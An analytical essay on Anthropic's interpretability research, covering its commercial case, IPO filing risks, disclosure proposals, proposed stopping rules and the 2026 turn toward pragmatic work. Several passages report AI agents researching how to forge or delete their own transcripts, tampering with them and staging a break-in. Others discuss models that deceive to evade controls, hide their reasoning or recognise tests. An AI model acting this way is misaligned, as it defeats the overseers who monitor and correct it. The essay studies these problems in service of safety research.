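Amodei also appealed to his competitors' commercial interests. He wrote in 2025 that businesses keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical jobs because nobody can set firm limits on its errors, and a few mistakes could do great harm. He added that the law is also an obstacle in some jobs, such as mortgage assessment, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions. In biology, AI has become good at predicting patterns in DNA and proteins, but people often cannot understand them, and some early papers suggested that interpretability could help.

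In "The Urgency of Interpretability", Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries that pay for explanations. He argued that competitors who did not want this to happen should invest more in the research themselves. The essay does not name a product, a customer or a sales target.

Anthropic may keep its advantage by keeping its best interpretability methods secret, but those methods can make other developers' models safer only if it shares them, which would shrink the advantage. Amodei was counting on rivals to invest in interpretability for fear of falling behind, which requires customers who would change suppliers to get better explanations. In November 2026 he described another way to influence rivals. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned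 down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. This could work for interpretability even if no customers pay for explanations.

Customers may also want different explanations from the ones safety researchers need. A bank wants a reason for each mortgage refusal that the applicant and the regulator will accept, while a safety researcher wants to know what a model would do in some rare situation, including anything it is hiding. A fluent but false account could satisfy the bank for years, and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders produce fluent descriptions that are partly invented. The bank could also use a simpler statistical model whose workings anyone can read. Customers could fund a lot of interpretability research without funding the kind that catches a deceptive model.

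Amodei said that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups, but gave no names or amounts. Anthropic has backed one such start-up, Goodfire, where Nick Cammarata works. Cammarata's argument that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition shows one benefit of these investments, since people outside Anthropic may question what its own team believes. The investment is hard to interpret as a business decision, because Anthropic would gain if Goodfire became more valuable, whether or not interpretability ever helped to sell Claude.

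### What the prospectus tells investors

Anthropic's prospectus, known as an S-1, would be a natural place to mention interpretability if it had become an important commercial advantage, but published accounts of the filing explain the company's growth in other ways. Revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's description of individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people try Claude on their own and then press their employers to buy it. Two business customers provide about a fifth of the revenue.

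Anthropic's revenue grew more than thirteenfold in a year while most of what happens inside its models remained unexplained. This cannot have been a serious obstacle to sales overall, although it may still prevent Claude from being used for some jobs. None of the ten main points thezvi drew from a close reading of the prospectus concerns interpretability. That is weak evidence about a document of more than 300 pages, but it suggests that interpretability is not central to how Anthropic presents its business.

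The warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing suggest a better commercial reason to invest in interpretability than the one Amodei gave. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the company tells investors its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and that a catastrophe could cause more damage than any insurer would cover. The filing also warns that some abilities may be discovered only after release, which could force Anthropic to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense". Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so their inclusion is weak evidence of how likely they are. But a tool that found these problems before release would save money even if no customer cared about explanations.

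To see how much, suppose that withdrawing a model costs $2 billion, that one release in twenty leads to a withdrawal, and that interpretability catches a quarter of the responsible problems that other tests would miss. The expected saving is

$2 billion × 0.05 × 0.25 = $25 million per release.

These figures are invented, but the calculation shows what Anthropic would need to measure. The last number matters most for interpretability, and Anthropic has not published an estimate of it.

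The research may not need to bring in revenue to satisfy shareholders. A single share gives the seven co-founders, including Olah, 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so buyers of ordinary shares could not vote to close his programme for bringing in no revenue. In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors that it "cannot assure" them it will achieve its stated purpose, the development of advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times.

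### Disclosure without a mandate

In 2025, Amodei made a deliberately modest request of legislators. He wanted developers to disclose their safety practices, "including how they’re using interpretability to test models before release", so that companies could learn from one another and the public could see which of them were behaving more responsibly. He thought it made no sense to mandate an "AI MRI" while the method was so undeveloped that nobody knew what a law should require.

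The caution was reasonable, because if a law had required every developer to scan its models in 2025, companies could have complied by running a sparse autoencoder and filing a list of features. Amodei later made the same point about AI laws in general, saying that in 2023 and 2024 he had feared early rules would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, partly so that the resulting information could help legislators write more precise rules later.

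By June 2026 he thought that time had come. He proposed treating frontier models somewhat like aircraft, with compulsory testing by qualified third parties and government power to block a release. Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework. Developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and a system card for each significantly more capable model, including a summary of their "testing methodologies and results". The duties cover biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control and automated AI research, but do not mention interpretability.

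A developer that used interpretability would probably describe it under testing methods. But a developer that had never used it could comply by describing its behavioural tests, and would not have to say that it had done nothing else. In 2025 Amodei wanted the public to be able to see this difference between companies, and his hope that they would compete to be responsible depends on the public seeing it.

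The framework could reward developers for not looking for deception in their models. Developers would have to report, within 15 days of discovery, a model that used deception to get around their controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke it. To make such a report, a developer must first distinguish deception from an ordinary mistake. A company with good internal tools would recognise more cases and have more to report, so it could look worse than a careless rival.

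Outside evaluators might not be able to fill the gap. The framework would give them access to a developer's most capable models but does not specify whether this includes the weights or internal activity. Without those, an evaluator could test how a model behaves but could not repeat an interpretability result. Embedded evaluators with an employee's access would be in a better position, and in November 2026 Amodei made them one of his five principles for legislation.

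Disclosure also lets the developer choose what the public learns. In his September essay, Amodei admits that in Anthropic's long model cards and risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). When Anthropic retired its interpretability goal in October, for instance, it did not say whether the tools had met the standard it had set. A more useful law would require developers to report which conclusions about a model changed because of internal evidence, and whether they had that evidence before the release.

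### Which predictions events could test

Amodei's claim about the smoking gun was the closest to a checkable prediction. He named the most likely source of persuasive evidence, and his later essays record what persuaded him. He gave no date or probability, and evidence could come from a less likely source first without contradicting him. Still, anyone who relied on the claim in April 2025 would have expected the evidence to come from the wrong source.

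The race argument is harder to check. Amodei said that powerful AI could arrive by the end of 2027, so he will not have been wrong if it doesn't. He also expected China to draw level without export controls, which nobody can test while the controls exist. The lead of one or two years that he expected with controls is easier to measure, for instance by comparing the dates on which American and Chinese models first reach the same test score. But he expected that lead only from "effective and well-enforced" controls, so a shorter one might mean that he was wrong or that officials had enforced the rules badly.

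Anthropic could test Amodei's commercial claim by publishing how much it earns from customers who chose Claude because of interpretability. He did not say how much revenue he expected or by when, so a low figure would be disappointing but would not prove him wrong.

The disclosure proposal rests on a prediction that companies will compete once the public can compare them. Researchers could test this prediction by counting the developers that reported interpretability results in their system cards before and after the state transparency laws took effect, and by looking for any release that a developer delayed because of what it found inside a model.

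## How long the investment should run, and what would end it

Anthropic's statements about interpretability give three reasons for patience: the science is slow, the benefit comes only if alignment turns out to be hard, and each partial advance is already useful. These reasons imply different results in the meantime, so a funder who switches between them can excuse any record. The funder can attribute a lack of useful results to slow science, say that ordinary tests did just as well because the hard cases have not arrived yet, or cite a single small success as evidence that partial advances are useful.

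### What each reason predicts

Amodei wrote in 2025 that the conventional wisdom for decades was that nobody could open the "black box" of a neural network, and that Olah was one of the first to try it systematically. A science this young may need many years before anyone can use it, but researchers should be able to measure progress even when it is slow. Methods that work on toy models should keep working on larger ones, and the share of a model that people can explain should rise. If neither happens over several years and several methods, the research is stuck, and a funder has good reason to stop.

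The share explained also depends on how fast models grow. Suppose the number of features that researchers have found in the company's best model doubles a times a year, while the number of features in that model doubles b times a year. If the share starts at s₀, then after t years it is

s₀ × 2^((a − b)t).

By 2025 Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. If the number it had found doubled every year and models did not grow, the team would find them all in about five years. If the total number of features also doubled every two years, it would need about ten. If the total doubled every year, the share found would stay at 3%. These rates are invented, but they show why a rising count of features is poor evidence that the research will finish.

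Expected progress in AI also limits how long the investment should run. *The Checklist* (2024), a personal essay by the head of one of Anthropic's safety research groups, assumes that AI able to replace people in any remote job will probably arrive this decade, if it is possible at all. The author expects that once models are broadly superhuman, automated systems will do whatever safety research remains, "leaving us with little left to do". On that view, it makes little sense to pay people for research that won't produce results until 2045. A company might leave the slowest research to AI systems and spend its money now on tools that help people decide whether to trust those systems.

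If interpretability helps only in hard cases, this justification predicts very little about ordinary years. As long as flawed models are easy to catch, cheaper tests will catch them and interpretability tools will look unnecessary. That is no argument against the investment, just as a year without a fire is no argument against a sprinkler system. Researchers can still test the tools by training a flawed model to pass every behavioural test and asking a team to find the flaw by examining its internals.

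Suppose a funder gives the tools a 50% chance of working in a real hard case. Tools that would work pass a drill 80% of the time, and tools that would not work pass 20% of the time. After three failed drills in a row, the chance that the tools would work is

(0.5 × 0.2³) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.8³) ≈ 1.5%.

That would justify stopping, as would a cheaper method that passed the same drills. But a drill counts only if behavioural tests fail to find the model's flaw, and most of the flawed models researchers have built so far do not meet that condition.

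*The Checklist* also argues that partial advances in interpretability would be valuable. It calls interpretability one of Anthropic's main distinguishing safety bets, and says the ultimate goal is still roughly to prove that a model has some property. A major success that fell short of this, it argues, would still supply some of the most trustworthy evidence in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe. It considers the best outcome unlikely and expects Anthropic to need other evidence too, such as experts' attempts to defeat its safeguards.

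If he is right about partial advances, funders hardly need patience, because each year's results can justify that year's funding. There should also be a growing list of decisions that people made differently because of evidence from inside a model. The funder should stop when that list stops growing, or when cheaper methods would have led to the same decisions.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about money and staff

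Anthropic's leaders have argued for this investment but have said very little about its size, so outsiders have only rough clues. The Astral Codex Ten account, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, says that tens of millions of dollars went into the whole field after the breakthrough of 2023. The paper on natural language autoencoders by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has 20 authors, all at Anthropic, but an author list can include people from several teams and omit people who worked on other projects.

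*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints a critic's list of complaints that includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. If the whole field of interpretability had received $50 million, a figure based on a blogger's estimate, that would be one ten-thousandth of the sum. The comparison is crude, partly because compute deals run for years. Still, it suggests that Anthropic could afford to fund the research for a very long time, and that a lack of money is unlikely to end it. Skilled people and time on the largest models are probably scarcer.

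Anthropic has recently disclosed some figures for its safety work as a whole. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company was postponing the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were following. The article does not report how many of them, if any, went to interpretability.

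There is also little evidence of whether the team is protected from product deadlines. *The Checklist* describes its author's own group as having a broad, long-term mandate, but that is a different group, and the description came more than two years before the interpretability team announced its new priorities. Interpretability researchers spend some time examining models before release, which ties part of their work to the release schedule. To judge whether Anthropic is funding interpretability patiently, an outsider would need to know how many people work on questions with no deadline, and whether that number falls when a release is near. Anthropic could publish both without revealing secrets about its models.

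### The December 2026 change of priorities

Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the interpretability team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but that over the previous year its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards research likely to help safety work immediately or in the medium term (6 to 18 months, by his definition). This is a team statement, not company policy, and neither Olah nor Amodei appears to have commented on it publicly.

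Lindsey says the main cause is Anthropic's need for interpretability that can catch misaligned behaviour as it happens and anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. He also cites models' growing ability to reason without writing their reasoning down, and the demand for forensic work after incidents, which includes explaining the causes clearly to the public. The team has worked on Anthropic's reports about its own cybersecurity incidents and about one involving a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

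OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July supports his concern about written reasoning, though not straightforwardly. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the agents had researched how to forge or delete those transcripts, and that METR found small alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated. The words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report, and METR could not even query the main model involved. A record of the models' internal activity would have been a useful check on transcripts that the agents had tampered with.

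But OpenAI also reported that its current monitor for written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. This cheaper method would apparently have been enough to stop the attack. The incident is therefore a better argument for using interpretability to investigate incidents than to warn of them, at least while agents still write down much of what they are planning.

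The team's current directions match the reasons Lindsey gives. Besides monitoring unspoken misalignment and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, the team continues basic research on how models think and how they generalise what they learn in some situations to others. Some of this research describes a model's thinking at higher levels of abstraction than individual features, which is where critics such as Hendrycks and Hiscott had wanted researchers to start.

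The team's informal notes still include parts of the older agenda. In May 2026 Anthropic reported a study of whether a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict how strongly it will steer the model's behaviour, which is a question about mechanisms in the old sense. In June, participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme were adapting sparse autoencoders to work with averages over whole turns of a conversation. The improved lens described in Anthropic's October notes also came from that programme. The notes don't make clear how many people still work towards a complete account of a model, and a company could continue several small projects, some by fellows, long after it had stopped expecting to reach that goal.

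Lindsey lists nearly the same uses that Elhage's team had in mind in 2021. But the belief that researchers should pursue full understanding first and expect the uses to follow has changed.

### DeepMind's earlier turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change almost exactly a year before. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues wrote that they had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of human-level AI. They said they did so because AI's rapid progress had created new problems and new chances to study them, and because complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach, while partial understanding had already proved useful.

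They openly admitted a mistake in how they had judged sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent much of 2024 working on. They had measured how closely the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations with few features active at once. The scores improved, but the researchers could not say what a better score meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was highly unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for the tool to be useful. In the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper on the method, they learned little about whether it would do what they had hoped.

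The researchers learned more from predictions that could fail. They had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than other classifiers, but it mostly did not. They also got poor results when they tried to use the features to make a model forget something.

The team now grounds its work in what it calls proxy tasks. Researchers name the real goal, such as trustworthy safety tests for advanced models, and choose an objective task on today's models that would show progress towards it. Before starting, they ask whether success would make them more confident that they had come closer to the goal. If it wouldn't, they need a different task. They also try simple methods before complicated ones. Exploratory projects can start from curiosity, but they eventually need a proxy task too, because the researchers found it easy to fool themselves without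 one.

The DeepMind team took its model case from Anthropic. Nanda began *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post, with the experiment in which Lindsey's team suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested. The researchers only had to subtract one direction and did not need to map the whole model. So Anthropic's interpretability team was already doing the kind of work DeepMind recommended before either team announced a change, and Lindsey's post describes a shift that was well under way.

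DeepMind's practice also has a drawback, because a team that picks only tasks it can score soon may never start on a question that takes ten years. One commenter on the post thought that asking how a project will have an impact, or whether it will produce benefits within ten years, steers people away from the most important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting the uses of a theory before inventing it. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, so anyone who thinks such improvements can greatly reduce the risk should prefer them. A third pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also helped create the dangers of AI.

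The Newton comparison is weaker than it sounds because it picks out two programmes that succeeded. Other people, equally curious, spent decades on theories that led nowhere and were forgotten, and a funder in 2026 cannot tell which kind of researcher is asking for money. One commenter, who had left interpretability off a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021, thought DeepMind's disappointment had been entirely foreseeable. He particularly blamed the field's deference to Olah. If he is partly right, a co-founder's prestige could keep a programme going even when the evidence is against it, although it has not stopped Anthropic's team from changing direction.

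Nanda's team at DeepMind argued only that more researchers should take the pragmatic approach "on the margin", given how many were already doing each kind of work. It did not argue that ambitious work should end, and could not rule out that such work would succeed with more time and investment. In December 2025 Anthropic's team was still publicly identified with the long-term agenda. By December 2026 both teams had moved toward pragmatic work, so the same argument is now a weaker reason for the next researcher to follow them. If few people are left doing ambitious work, adding one more may be worth more than adding another person to build monitors.

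The best new argument for continuing comes from Goodfire, in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It contrasts studying a network's own neurons and circuits directly with training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to untangle the network and studying that model instead. The field adopted the second method because networks looked hopelessly tangled. One of the main examples of this tangling was the last layer of InceptionV1, an early vision model, where researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the model's size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

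Goodfire also offers evidence from language models. According to testingthewaters' summary, researchers can remove the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each input, and raise its error by only 2.9%. That leaves far fewer active neurons to explain at any given moment.

Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and specialists have been cooler about it than outsiders. thezvi quotes an observer who saw OpenAI staff from outside the field ecstatic about the essay, while interpretability researchers said it was fine. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful essay about the claim, warns that he may be wrong about the finding or about what it means. It also mentions that he once left interpretability, pessimistic about its future. His return is a small reason to be wary of experts' discouragement, including that of 2025.

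### Two readings of Anthropic's change

On the favourable reading, the long investment succeeded. Researchers built their skills over years of work on an impractical question, so when models began to recognise tests and hide what they were doing, Anthropic had people who could examine the models' internals. The company used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and Lindsey describes more demand for such work than before. A team in that position would naturally turn to the work its colleagues were asking for.

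On the other reading, the original aim had suffered a setback and the team moved to something it could do. The tools that have helped most do not come from breaking a model into all its parts. One is an autoencoder that translates an activation into sentences without showing how the model computed it. Another is a direction that corresponds to the model suspecting it is being tested, which is close to the simplest tool in the field. According to the Astral Codex Ten account, researchers gave up on finding a single master technique after methods that had worked on toy models failed on real ones. DeepMind gave disappointment with the ambitious goals as one of its reasons. The pressures described in Lindsey's post all come from what safety work needs. That fits the first reading, but a team that preferred to announce its new work without dwelling on the old might have written the same thing.

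The two readings are partly compatible. The investment has produced usable tools, and the 2023 aim of a list of features complete enough to rule out dangerous behaviour is still far from being met. Most of the practical benefit so far seems to have come from skills and partial tools, which supports the argument for partial advances more than the argument for waiting. It is not yet clear whether the setback caused the change of priorities or only made it easier.

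Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how well its explanations account for one fixed model, measured the same way each year since 2023. If the figure was still rising when people left the older agenda, urgent work probably drew them away, but if it had been flat for a year or two, they probably left because they were stuck. It would also help to know which useful tools depended on the older work. A fair test would give the same models and the same amount of time to a capable group that had never studied features and circuits, and see whether its monitors and diagnoses were as good as Anthropic's.

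Cammarata's claim may provide a third test. If other researchers confirm it on frontier models, full understanding would become much easier to pursue. A team that had left because the work had stalled would then have a strong reason to return, while one that had left because of incidents and hidden reasoning would still face both and would probably not return. The test works only if those pressures have not eased in the meantime.

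### What a stopping rule could look like

In 2023 Anthropic promised to change course if other work looked more promising, but didn't say how it would judge that. The team has now changed course within interpretability, and without a standard set beforehand, it's impossible to say whether the change came too early, too late or on time. A funder could avoid this problem by choosing one reason for patience in advance and attaching a rule to it. The numbers below are only examples.

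| Reason for patience | Result to publish each year | Stop or cut back if |
|---|---|---|
| The science is slow | Share of a fixed model's behaviour that the explanations reproduce | The share has not risen for three years, over at least two different methods |
| The payoff comes in hard cases | Results on models that outsiders trained to pass all behavioural tests | The team fails three drills in a row, or a cheaper method passes them |
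| Partial advances are useful | Decisions that internal evidence changed | Two years pass without one that cheaper methods would have missed |

The rule for slow science requires more than one method because a tool can fail even when the goal is sound. DeepMind's year on sparse autoencoders was a reason to drop that tool, or at least to measure it differently, but it was much weaker evidence about whether people can understand networks. If Cammarata is right, the field's mistake was to spend so long untangling networks that were already fairly readable. Funders can therefore give up on a method quickly and keep supporting the goal. Six months is long enough to find out whether a new tool beats a linear probe at a useful task, but far too short to judge the whole field.

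Stopping is also hard to reverse. Researchers who know a company's models well would take other jobs, and a new team might need years to catch up, which would be too late if dangerous systems arrived first. This is a reason to shrink the programme to a small group rather than close it, provided that the group's size is fixed and the company doesn't reassign its members whenever a release is due. Anthropic's team has just turned to work with a horizon of 6 to 18 months, so the most informative figure the company could publish is how many team members are still allowed to take longer.
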